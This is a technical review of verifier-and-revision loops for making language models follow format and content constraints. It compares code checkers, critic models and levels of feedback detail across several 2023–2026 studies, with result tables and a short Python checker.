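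During training, an outside editor looked for the first place where the procedure went wrong, such as a review that missed a violation or a final response that didn't match the corrected draft. The editor replaced a few words there, and the model continued writing from that point. Training then made the model more likely to produce the replacement words in that position. This moved the outside verdict from inference to training.

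Each training example had only one constraint, which came from one of three IFEval types about forbidden words and capital letters. The researchers then measured accuracy per constraint on IFEval, averaged over constraint types.

| Constraint types | Constraints in the prompt | Before training | After training, procedure not requested | After training, procedure requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | one | 85% | 89% | 96% |
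| In the training data | several | 81% | 85% | 85% |
| Not in the training data | one | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Not in the training data | several | 90% | 89% | 88% |

The clearest improvement was on single constraints of the trained types, where the total gain was 11 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). On prompts with several constraints, which are harder and matter most for complex instructions, asking the model to use the procedure added nothing to the effect of training. On new types of constraint, accuracy fell slightly when the model used the procedure, although the drop could be due to chance. Learning to review for particular faults did not make the model better at reviewing in general.

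### Finding faults was the weaker skill

Yakovleva and colleagues also measured detection and revision separately. Of 631 drafts that violated a constraint, the trained model flagged and revised only 18%. Its revisions succeeded 62% of the time, so it repaired about 11% of the faulty drafts.

Better repair alone could not have raised that figure above 18%, because the model never tried to fix the other drafts. If it had found every violation and repaired them at the same rate, it would have fixed 62%. The 62% estimate is probably too high, since the violations it noticed may also have been the easiest to fix. Even so, detection had far more room for improvement than repair.

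This fits the evidence from RefineBench and ComplexInstruct, where models did much better once something else identified the faults. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models could correct reasoning errors when told where the errors were. The failed revisions in *Self-Refine* fit less well, because the most common problem was an unsuitable fix. But those were maths and programming tasks, where someone can spot an error without knowing the solution. With many writing constraints, the fault largely determines the fix, so a model told that its tweet contains a forbidden hashtag only has to remove it.

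Some weaker models lacked both skills. Madaan and colleagues gave correct feedback to Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, and it often repeated its previous answer or invented a conversation instead of revising. Llama-3.1-8B passed only 30.1% of RefineBench problems even after being told four times which items it had failed. Those problems require expert knowledge, though, which a verifier can't supply by pointing out a gap. Deleting a comma or adding a bullet point is much easier, so an accurate check can help even a small model meet constraints of that kind.

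## Turning an instruction into checks

To check a response, a loop splits the user's instruction into constraints, chooses a checker for each one, fills in the checker's settings, and runs it. A mistake in any of the first three steps can lead to a wrong verdict even if the checker works perfectly.

In DVR, the language model does the first three steps itself. One prompt asks it to list the format constraints and ignore the rest of the request, and another asks it to assign each constraint to a category that has its own tool. In the request for a text about music, three of the six constraints would become:

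| Constraint | Tool | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 sentences | sentence counter | at most 4 |
| Use the keyword "artists" | keyword search | "artists" |
| At least 3 placeholders | placeholder counter | at least 3 |

The first setting is easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues present a word counter, written by GPT-4o, that fails a response only if its word count exceeds the maximum, so the maximum for "fewer than 50 words" must be 49. If the model copies the 50 from the instruction, a response of exactly 50 words incorrectly passes.

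DVR's selection prompt tells the model that one of the categories always fits. This is true for ComplexInstruct but not for ordinary requests. If a user asks for a mean tone, none of the 21 format checks fits, but the model must still pick one. A "none of these" option would let the loop send such constraints to a classifier or a critic instead.

Real requests are also harder to split. Ferraz and colleagues had to correct or rewrite 42.4% of GPT-4's 302 attempts when they checked the RealInstruct test set. Part of the difficulty is deciding how finely to split a request. One user wanted a blog post answering 11 questions about toasters. In their sample solution, the researchers merged related questions and split the request into eight constraints. If a post answers only part of a merged constraint, a bare "fail" doesn't identify the missing part.

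### A checker for exactly four bullet points

Once the constraint and its setting are clear, the checker can be very short. This one is in Python:

```
import re

def check_bullets(response, required=4):
    pattern = r"^[ \t]*[-*] "
    found = len(re.findall(pattern, response, re.MULTILINE))
    if found == required:
        return True
    if found < required:
        return f"Found {found} bullet points. Add {required - found}."
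    return f"Found {found} bullet points. Remove {found - required}."
```

The pattern counts lines that begin with a hyphen or an asterisk followed by a space. Suppose a response has four good bullet points, each marked with "•". The checker counts none and returns an instruction to add four more. This is a false reject, in which a verifier fails a good response. If the model then adds four points marked with hyphens, the reader sees eight bullet points, but the checker counts four and makes a false accept, in which a verifier passes a bad response.

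*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for AI agents that write plans. The verifier rejects a valid plan, the repair breaks it, and the verifier accepts the broken version, so the log would show a successful repair.

Adding "•" to the pattern fixes this case, but indented sub-points would still count towards the four. Whether they should count depends on what the user meant.

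Cleaning the text before checking it prevents some errors. Vasileva removed bold marks, italic marks and headings, but kept bullets, code blocks and tables. An opening remark such as "Here is your essay" would otherwise count towards a word limit, so Vasileva told models to put their answers between tags and checked only that part. Twelve of the 15 models did so at least 90% of the time, but Gemini Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole response.

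Language models can write most of these checkers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a script for each of DVR's 21 constraint types, and all worked except a title checker that mishandled a blank title. The researchers suggest saving the scripts for reuse, which also means a developer has to review each one only once.

That review should include unusual inputs. The lowercase checker in Zhang and colleagues' paper uses Python's `islower` function, which returns "false" for text with no letters that have a lowercase form. The checker would therefore reject any response written entirely in Japanese characters, and its message would list no words to correct.

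### Missed constraints and added ones

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well four models chose tools. In the table below, precision is the share of the chosen tools that the instruction needed, and recall is the share of the needed tools that the model chose. Exact match is the share of instructions for which the model chose every needed tool and no others. Exact match doesn't cover the settings.

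| | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93.0% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.4% | 89.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.4% | 96.4% | 86.4% |

All four models left out tools more often than they added wrong ones. For every 100 tools the instructions needed, Mistral-7B missed about 19 and added about 6 wrong ones. If its misses were independent, it would find all six tools for a six-constraint instruction 29% of the time (0.814⁶), compared with 80% for Llama-3.1-70B.

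If the model leaves a constraint out of the checks, the loop can't detect or repair a violation of it, even one introduced by a later revision. But the draft may comply anyway. Llama-3.1-8B met 84.9% of keyword constraints on ComplexInstruct without any revision, so leaving one out would usually do no harm.

When the model adds a constraint that the user never set, the loop can reject a response that is already correct. For example, the model might turn "include the word 'mutations'" into a ban on that word. The loop would then delete the required keyword and never put it back, because the real constraint is missing from its list. An added constraint that the model can't satisfy can also use up DVR's five attempts.

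When an application sends the same kind of request many times, a developer can avoid both errors by writing the list of constraints once by hand. The model then only has to draft and revise.

### Topic, tone and other matters of judgement

DVR can use existing classifiers to check topic and sentiment. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CoDI, a set of 500 instructions that each specify a topic and a sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 68.6% of them with a single response, 81.4% with resampling and 94.6% with DVR. However, a classifier has a fixed set of labels, so one that sorts texts into positive and negative can't judge whether a Twitter post is both funny and mean.

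A critic can judge any constraint that someone can put into words, but its verdicts are less reliable. To measure this, Ferraz and colleagues created EvalJudge, which pairs 982 constraints from RealInstruct with responses from two small models. The researchers' own labels serve as the standard. Because 81.4% of the constraints were satisfied, a judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right 81.4% of the time without finding a single violation. A better measure is the F1 score for violations:

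F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of reported violations that are real, and R is the share of real violations that the judge reports. The last column gives each judge's agreement (Cohen's kappa) with the majority vote of two groups of crowd workers and the researchers.

| Judge | F1 for violations | Kappa with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, first group | 75.9% | 0.77 |
| Crowd workers, second group | 66.9% | 0.66 |
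| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning first | 65.5% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 54.9% | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a critic | 39.5% | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning first | 21.9% | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16.6% | 0.09 |

The kappa column is biased towards the crowd workers because their own votes helped decide the majority. Measured against the researchers' labels alone, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.58 and the second group scored 0.60, so GPT-4-Turbo was about as reliable as that group. The three sets of human labels were only moderately consistent with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 (a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two annotators).

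The prompting method also affected accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 for violations was 48.5% when it judged all the constraints of an instruction at once, 54.8% when it judged them one at a time, and 65.5% when it also reasoned before each verdict. The most accurate method cost $8.30 for the whole set, about twice as much as the least accurate, while each group of crowd workers cost $300.

Newer judge models still miss violations. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 842 instructions. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 for detecting violations was 68.1% and GPT-5.1's was 61.0%, compared with 74.4% for people. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 49.6% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable with EvalJudge's because the instructions and responses differ. Judges did worse on style constraints than on objective ones, and worse when instructions had more constraints or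 responses were better. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) likewise found that reliability varied with the type and number of constraints.

Response quality matters when a developer tests a critic. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested judges on answers that models had written either to satisfy a constraint or to violate it on purpose. Deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than near misses, so a critic that does well on them may do worse on a strong model's almost-correct responses.

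### How much a better critic improves the result

Ferraz and colleagues also compared critics in the DeCRIM loop. Mistral 7B wrote and revised every response, while the researchers varied the critic and the source of the constraint list. One critic was another copy of Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning and verdicts. Another, the oracle, was the strongest critic available for each test, which was GPT-4-Turbo for RealInstruct and the loose version of the checking program for IFEval.

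The table gives the instruction satisfaction rate. The baseline is a single response to a prompt that ends by telling the model to "make sure" to follow all the constraints. The figures in brackets are percentage-point gains over this baseline.

| Constraint list | Critic | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none (baseline) | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Mistral itself | 75.2% (−1.6) | 60.1% (0.0) |
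| Mistral's own | fine-tuned Mistral | 80.5% (+3.7) | 60.8% (+0.7) |
| correct list | Mistral itself | 78.5% (+1.7) | 62.3% (+2.2) |
| correct list | fine-tuned Mistral | 82.4% (+5.6) | 64.9% (+4.8) |
| correct list | GPT-4 | not tested | 68.2% (+8.1) |
| correct list | oracle | 93.7% (+16.9) | 80.4% (+20.3) |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 7.3% and 8.0% for the fine-tuned critic with the correct list. These percentages are relative to the baseline and correspond to the 5.6 and 4.8 points in the table.

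Mistral gained nothing when it did every step itself, as expected from the evidence on self-correction. Using the correct list of checks helped, particularly on IFEval, where it raised the gain with the fine-tuned critic from 0.7 to 4.8 points. Replacing the fine-tuned critic with the oracle, with the same list, helped more, adding another 11.3 points on RealInstruct and 15.5 on IFEval.

The IFEval results are a strong reason to use code for any constraint it can check. Mistral gained 8.1 points with GPT-4 as the critic and 20.3 with the checking program. GPT-4 often misjudged whether responses satisfied these constraints. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints, was 62.9% on Mistral's baseline responses.

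These gains are all somewhat inflated, because the researchers report the best score from up to ten rounds. The smaller differences may also be due to chance, since 1.6 points on RealInstruct is only about five instructions. The oracle results are the most inflated, because the same verifier both guided the revisions and graded them.

An inaccurate critic can make a response worse. With the fine-tuned critic and the correct list, Vicuna 7B's score on RealInstruct fell from 57.6% to 57.0%, while the oracle raised it to 91.7%. Ferraz and colleagues attribute the fall to needless revision of good responses and failure to fix bad ones. The drop amounts to only about two instructions, but the critic clearly provided little of the feedback that Vicuna could have used to improve.

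### Combining code and critics in one formula

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* introduced the verifier NSVIF in January 2026. NSVIF combines code and critics by treating the instruction as a constraint satisfaction problem, which is a set of conditions joined by a logical formula.

The formula matters when an instruction is more than a list of requirements. Suppose a user wants bullet points or a numbered list, but not both. If B means that the response has bullet points and N that it has a numbered list, the instruction is

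(B or N) and not (B and N)

DVR requires a response to pass every tool's check, so if it split this instruction into a bullet-point check and a numbered-list check, it would reject every correct response.

NSVIF works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the constraints and writes the formula that connects them.
2. It classifies each constraint as logical, such as a word limit, or semantic, such as a positive tone.
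3. For a logical constraint, it writes a Python program to check the response. For a semantic one, it writes a short prompt for a critic.
4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results into a verdict.

If a Python program crashes, the model has three attempts to fix it before a critic takes over. When a response fails, NSVIF reports which constraints it violated and includes the relevant code or the critic's reasoning.

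The researchers tested NSVIF on 820 pairs of instructions and responses, of which 429 contained a violation. The table shows results for GPT-4.1.

| | Correct verdicts | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic judges the whole instruction | 57.4% | 347 | 2 |
| Several critics debate the verdict | 78.4% | 117 | 60 |
| NSVIF with critics instead of code | 84.1% | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF | 95.0% | 23 | 18 |

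The single critic passed 347 of the 429 bad responses, or 81%. A loop that relied on it would have left most violations uncorrected. Separate checks and the formula brought the share of correct verdicts to 84.1%, and using code for the logical constraints raised it to 95.0%. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

All 23 remaining false accepts occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the response while copying it into the checker, and the altered text complied. A developer could probably prevent this by having ordinary code pass the original text to the checker. Of the 18 false rejects, 12 came from wrong judgements about semantic constraints. The test included only two semantic types, topic and tone, which the researchers chose because they are relatively objective. Accuracy on a wider range of real requests would probably be lower.

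NSVIF also needs a capable model. GPT-4o-mini found all the constraints in 734 of the 820 instructions, but misclassified at least one in 508. For example, it might check a topic constraint with code that accepts a text about education only if it contains the word "education". With NSVIF, it recognised 24.5% of the good responses, compared with 95.9% when it judged the whole instruction directly. Its share of correct verdicts still rose from 54.1% to 60.4%, because it accepted almost every response when judging directly. But in a revision loop, GPT-4o-mini with NSVIF would have sent three-quarters of the good responses back for needless changes.

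A small test on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed suggests that NSVIF's explanations help with revision. When given the explanations, GPT-4.1 produced a passing response to every instruction in fewer than five rounds. When told only that its response had failed, it still failed three of them after 15 rounds. Nine instructions are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and NSVIF also judged the final responses.

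### What happens when a counter is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how accurate a loop's checks need to be by deliberately making DVR's counters inaccurate. They used 600 instructions with a word limit and 600 with a sentence limit. They added a random error to each count in one condition and the same fixed number to every count in the other. The table shows the largest errors they tried.

| Counter | Limit met | All constraints met |
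|---|---|---|
| **Word limits** | | |
| No revision | 68.2% | 10.2% |
| Accurate | 88.0% | 48.2% |
| Random error, standard deviation 20 words | 81.5% | 43.7% |
| Always 20 words too high | 82.7% | 45.7% |
| **Sentence limits** | | |
| No revision | 56.3% | 10.2% |
| Accurate | 74.5% | 42.8% |
| Random error, standard deviation 4 sentences | 60.5% | 34.3% |
| Always 4 sentences too high | 56.5% | 31.3% |

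One bad checker reduces the benefit of a revision loop but doesn't eliminate it. DVR still fully satisfied at least three times as many instructions as the model did without revision, because the tools for the other constraints kept working.

Counting errors mattered more for sentences than for words because the sentence limits were only three to five. A constant error of one sentence cut compliance with the limit from 74.5% to 64.7%. The word limits ranged from 10 to 100, and a constant error of five words lowered compliance by less than one percentage point.

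A sentence counter that is always four too high reports at least five sentences for every response, since every response has at least one. It therefore passes every response when the instruction requires at least three, four or five sentences and fails every response when the instruction requires fewer than that, so its results give no information about compliance. This explains why responses met the limit only 56.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate without revision.

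It may also partly explain why the share of instructions satisfied in full fell from 42.8% to 31.3%, since DVR may use up its attempts on a limit that no revision can meet while other violations remain.

### False accepts and false rejects

If no other check fails, a false accept ends the loop, and the user gets a response with a violation that another round might have fixed. A false reject sends a good response back for revision, which takes time and may introduce a violation. Which error does more damage depends largely on how often drafts are already correct.

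In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied this with TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. Each of their 100 tasks asked a model to change an existing drawing, for example by removing the teeth from a shark. Code can't reliably check whether such an edit is right, so the verifiers were language models that looked at the code, the image or both. Each loop ran for up to five rounds, and people rated the resulting drawings.

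The verifiers accepted too many imperfect drawings. When Gemini 3 Flash judged its own drawings from both code and images, it accepted 95% of the perfect ones, but only 71% of the drawings it accepted were perfect. When Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model, judged its own drawings, only 28% of those it accepted were perfect.

Gemini's F1 score of 0.815 was the best in the study, but it is less impressive than it sounds because most of Gemini's first attempts were already perfect, and F1 here measures how well the verifier identifies perfect drawings. Another verifier scored 0.751 on Gemini's drawings with its acceptance threshold set to zero, so that it accepted every drawing.

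One verifier in the study responded to every drawing, good or bad, with a message that the edit had not been applied and a request to apply it. Qwen, which got only 20 to 24 of the 100 edits right at first, still improved to roughly 28 to 30 with this verifier. Gemini, which got about 75 right at first and so had many more good drawings to spoil, got worse.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let q be the share of responses that are correct before a round, a the false accept rate and r the false reject rate. Let p be the repair rate, the probability that revision fixes a bad response, and d the probability that it spoils a good one. If the loop revises only the responses it rejects, the share of correct responses changes by

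(1 − q)(1 − a)p − q·r·d

The first term is the gain from repairs, which false accepts reduce. The second is the loss from needless edits, which false rejects cause. Suppose p is 30% and d is 20%, and the verifier rejects everything, so a is 0 and r is 100%. One round then adds 19 percentage points if 22% of the responses are correct at first, but subtracts 7.5 if 75% are correct.

The two models also benefited from different kinds of verifier. Feedback from Gemini raised Qwen's total to between 33 and 36 perfect edits, so specific advice helped Qwen more than a blanket request to try again. For Gemini's own drawings, the best language-model verifier added only about two. Gemini reached its highest total, 85, with a verifier that gave no advice. It scored each drawing by its similarity to versions that people had rated perfect, and stopped the loop once a drawing was right. This verifier needs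 examples of the correct result, so it isn't available for new tasks, but it shows how much a strong model can gain from accurate stopping alone.

False accepts also accumulate, because each round gives the verifier another chance to accept a bad response. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this in a five-turn loop for questions about medical images. The verifier falsely accepted 87.67% of the initially wrong answers at some point. If its errors were independent and the answers stayed wrong, a false accept rate of about 34% per turn would produce that total (1 − 0.66⁵). A better verifier reduced the total to 42.72%, which corresponds to about 11% per turn.

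Extra rounds therefore give a weak critic more chances to approve a bad response. Running the critic again before accepting a response can help, but only if its errors vary between attempts. It would not help the bullet-point checker, which would miss the "•" every time. Testing the checks on a few dozen human-labelled responses would expose that kind of error before it reaches users.

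## How much the feedback says: from pass or fail to the location of the error

When a response fails a check, the verifier can return anything from a single word to an exact correction. Suppose a user bans commas and the draft contains four of them. One of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues published for DVR covers this case. Split into parts, with a bare verdict added at the top, it shows how much detail a message can carry:

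| Level of detail | Message |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The response failed. |
| Failed constraint | It breaks the rule against commas. |
| Expected and observed values | It should contain 0 commas but contains 4. |
| Location | There is a comma between "museum" and "visitors", another between "installations" and "each", and so on. |
| Suggested change | Remove all the commas. |

A line of feedback helps only if the model could not have inferred it from the lines above. For example, anyone who knows about the ban can infer the suggested change. If the ban were the only constraint, a fail verdict alone would show that it had been broken. With six constraints, a fail verdict is compatible with 63 combinations of failures (2⁶ − 1), and the model has to work out which one applies.

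Some levels of feedback don't apply to some constraints. If a text is 20 words too long or lacks a required keyword, the error has no particular location. For length limits, the values matter most because they show how much to cut. DVR's published word counter gives only the count and the limit.

### Early evidence from reasoning errors

The case for detailed feedback began with tests on puzzles. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models could find a mistake and whether they could fix it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step in each, if there was one. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly identified that step, or the absence of one, only 52.9% of the time.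 People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

To test correction, the researchers cut each faulty solution just before the wrong step. PaLM 2 then wrote a different step and continued to a new answer. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the type of puzzle. Cutting at a random step instead repaired between 5% and 22%.

Giving the location therefore helped considerably, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so the paper's title is somewhat optimistic. PaLM 2 also received no message about its mistake, so the experiment measured the benefit of rewriting from the right place, not of describing the error in words. A writing loop could apply the same idea by having the model replace only the sentence that contains a banned word.

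Feedback on where an error is can help even if it is sometimes wrong. Tyen and colleagues simulated less accurate error finders and found that, for most puzzles, once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled. That accuracy remained hard to reach. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the first error in students' maths solutions even when given a correct solution.

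### Verdicts, named constraints and full messages on ComplexInstruct

Zhang and colleagues compared several levels of feedback on instructions for written texts. They adapted two earlier methods, ReAct and CRITIC. The adapted ReAct tells the model only whether the response meets all the constraints, while the adapted CRITIC tells it which constraint failed. DVR gives it the tool's full message. The table shows the instruction satisfaction rate, with resampling as the condition without feedback.

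| | Llama-3.1-8B, one constraint | Llama-3.1-8B, six constraints | Mistral-7B, one constraint | Mistral-7B, six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback (resampling) | 92.1% | 36.3% | 78.4% | 6.8% |
| Verdict (ReAct) | 94.2% | 37.2% | 86.0% | 10.7% |
| Failed constraint (CRITIC) | 93.8% | 43.2% | 88.9% | 18.1% |
| Full message and past examples (DVR) | 95.2% | 49.6% | 95.0% | 23.4% |

With six constraints, the pass-or-fail verdict raised Llama's rate by less than a point over resampling, which could be chance. Naming the failed constraint added another 6.0 points for Llama and 7.4 for Mistral. DVR added a further 6.4 points for Llama and 5.3 for Mistral.

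With only one constraint, a fail verdict already identifies what failed, so naming the constraint should add little. The two methods differed by 0.4 points for Llama and 2.9 for Mistral. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern. Naming the failed constraint raised its score by 0.6 points when there was one constraint and by 9.2 when there were six, so even this model evidently could not reliably work out which of six constraints it had missed.

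The step from CRITIC to DVR is harder to interpret because DVR also puts retrieved examples of past revisions in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that removing either the examples or the detailed messages reduced the gain. In their timing test, ReAct (36.5 seconds per instruction) and CRITIC (38.0) both took longer than DVR, so extra computing is unlikely to explain the gain.

### Did the positions of the commas help?

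In DVR's most striking result, Mistral-7B obeyed the comma ban 72.9% of the time, up from 24.3% without revision. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tool's message, which marks the position of every comma.

The marked positions may well have helped, but this comparison can't show how much. It sets DVR as a whole against no revision at all, so the increase also includes the effects of the verdict, the retrieved examples and the additional attempts. Mistral also had unusually many failures to repair. A fairer measure is the share of failures that DVR removed:

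| Constraint type (Mistral-7B) | Without revision | With DVR | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 24.3% | 72.9% | 64% |
| Postscripts and placeholders | 76.4% | 88.9% | 53% |
| Length | 50.4% | 73.2% | 46% |
| Upper and lower case | 70.1% | 81.3% | 37% |
| Keywords and letter counts | 76.0% | 84.2% | 34% |

Commas still come first, but by a smaller margin than the raw scores suggest. DVR's lowercase tool also lists the offending words, yet DVR removed only 37% of the failures in the row for upper and lower case. However, that row also includes rules about how many words should be in capitals, for which a list of words may be less helpful. Isolating the benefit of the positions would require returning the same drafts to the model with and without them.

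### When the model can find the fault itself

The results for one and six constraints suggest a way to predict when a bare verdict is enough. Let p be the repair rate when the message identifies the fault, and let g be the probability that the model can identify the fault from the verdict alone. If a wrong guess never leads to a repair, the repair rate with a bare verdict is

g × p

Suppose one of six constraints has failed and p is 60%. A model that guesses at random has a g of 1/6, so its repair rate is 10%. A model that can always find the fault has a g of 1 and gains nothing from a more detailed message. A verdict should therefore help a model that diagnoses its own errors well, but do little for a model that doesn't or for a fault that no one could infer from the prompt.

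*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a well-controlled test of this on programming tasks. In every condition, each model had up to five attempts and succeeded if any of them passed, so selecting the best of several attempts cannot explain the differences between conditions. In the first condition, the attempts were independent. In the second, the model saw its earlier programs and a message that they had failed hidden tests. In the third, it also saw up to two of the failed tests, with the expected and actual outputs. Each figure below averages three runs on 45 tasks (MBPP Pro) or 40 tasks (HumanEval Pro).

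| | No feedback | Verdict | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MBPP Pro** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| **HumanEval Pro** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
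| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The verdict raised Sonnet's scores by 17 and 26 points, but DeepSeek's and Qwen's by no more than 3.3. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can reason about why its code failed. That fits the prediction, although they did not separately measure each model's ability to find faults. Sonnet and DeepSeek had similar scores without feedback, so initial programming skill doesn't explain the difference.

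Every model did best when the feedback included the failed tests. Part of this gain may come from learning what the tests expect, which the original task did not fully specify. The feedback message asked models to fix the general logic and not write code for those particular cases, but the researchers do not report how often the models complied.

### Requirements the model could not see

Yen and colleagues also tested feedback on tasks in which the model plays a specialised role. In one, it reviews material for a podcast under 18 ethics and safety requirements. A separate checklist determines the grade. They measured how many of the requirements that failed in the first attempt passed in the best later attempt, pooling results from five models with 30 tasks each.

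Independent attempts repaired 36.5% of the failed requirements, and attempts after a bare verdict repaired 34.4%. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −11.5 to +5.8 points). Even Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from the verdict. Attempts after a critique from a model that had not seen the checklist did no better, at 36.8%, while attempts after a critique written with the checklist repaired 73.8%.

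A critique without the checklist can be as long and specific as one with it, so the amount of text did not determine how useful a critique was. Such critiques could even do harm. Opus 4.7 repaired only 26.0% of the failed requirements after receiving them, compared with 37.2% through independent attempts, probably because the critiques drew its attention to the wrong things.

The checklist helps more here than a developer should expect it to with ordinary constraints, because some of its items are hard to infer from the prompt. In one task, the assistant is a strength coach for women, and a 20-year-old user on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The model has to refuse and give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused but cited the netball team instead. A bare "failed" doesn't show what is missing from such a refusal. Lee and colleagues' RefineBench had the same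 complication.

Results on AdvancedIF, a test of complex instructions, are closer to the usual case. Yen and colleagues gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, a verdict on each requirement after every failed attempt. On 30 tasks, the average success rate within five attempts was 68% for independent attempts and 98% with this feedback. No models were given only a pass or fail verdict on the whole response, so the comparison can't separate the effect of naming the failures from that of seeing the failed draft. One model both provided the feedback and graded the results, which may inflate the gain.

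### A high score for bare verdicts on graphs

Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about bare pass-or-fail verdicts in *GraphInstruct*. Their instructions ask for a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), that meets conditions such as having exactly 15 nodes. They scored GPT-4o-mini on a quality scale from 0 to 1 that combines compliance with other measures.

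In Wei and colleagues' results, three attempts without a verifier scored 0.749, and a loop of up to three rounds with only a pass-or-fail verdict scored 0.795. Naming the kind of constraint that had failed raised the score to 0.802, and adding expected and observed values raised it to 0.810. The verdict therefore accounted for 0.046 of the total gain of 0.061, or 75%. This doesn't match their claim that the richness of the feedback is the main source of improvement.

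The 75% figure also combines the effect of giving the model a verdict with the effect of keeping the best graph. In the conditions with a verifier, the loop kept a new graph only if it satisfied more constraints than the old one. Without a verifier, it returned the last attempt, good or bad.

On ComplexInstruct, Llama-3.1-8B's gain with ReAct is 49% of its gain with DVR when both are measured from a single response (25.3% compliance with six constraints). The share falls to 7% when both are measured from resampling, which already uses the tools to pick the best response, so most of the apparent benefit of the verdict came from selection. The same is probably true of GraphInstruct, but confirming it would require another condition in which the verifier picks the best of several independent graphs.

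### Translating requirements into temporal logic

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) studies translation into signal temporal logic, a formal language for specifying how measured quantities may change over time. Engineers use it to state rules for vehicles and robots. In the paper's system, a model writes a formula, which is translated back into ordinary language. A person can confirm that the translation matches the intended meaning or write a correction. In the main experiments, a judge model took the person's place.

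In one example, the user said that a projector blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. Qwen2.5-3B wrote a formula that required the blind to be closed only at some point during that time. After corrective feedback that being closed for an instant was not enough, the model wrote the right formula.

Ye and Yin compared such corrections with a generic message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again. Both conditions allowed up to ten rounds.

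| | One attempt | Generic retry | Specific correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 17.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 89.9% | 99.5% |

Specific corrections beat generic retries by 9.6 to 26.5 points. The figures for one attempt come from a separate experiment, so differences of a few points between the first two columns may not mean much. Even so, the generic message clearly didn't help any of the models much.

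The results for the two Qwen2.5 models fit the idea that weaker models can't diagnose their own errors. The results for Qwen3.8-Max need another explanation, because a model that is right nearly 90% of the time should be able to find some of its mistakes. Missing information is a likely cause. Of the 500 requirements in the test, 43 (8.6%) omit something the formula needs, such as a time limit. A correction can supply the missing detail, which the model can't work out by reasoning. That 8.6% is close to the 9.6 points that Qwen3.8-Max gained from specific corrections.

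Some models were too weak to use even a specific correction. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, despite an average of more than eight corrections per requirement. On a requirement that combined four constraints on a delivery robot, Qwen2.5-3B had fixed the first constraint by the fourth round, but then repeated the same formula until the tenth, although the user restated the missing parts every time.

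### Adding the suspect line to a failed test

A failed test shows that a program gives the wrong output, but the programmer still has to find the line that causes it. *FLARE* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict that line. It uses the program and the probabilities that the language model assigned to each piece of code, because language models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes. In a separate test, the small model's first guess was right 67% of the time.

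The researchers then removed each kind of feedback in turn, using GPT-4o-mini on competition problems (LiveCodeBench) and practical programming tasks (BigCodeBench). They ran the loop for up to five rounds, with one revision per round.

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 44.0% | 36.2% |
| Suspect line only | 50.9% | 50.4% |
| Test results only | 50.3% | 53.8% |
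| Test results and suspect line | 54.9% | 58.5% |

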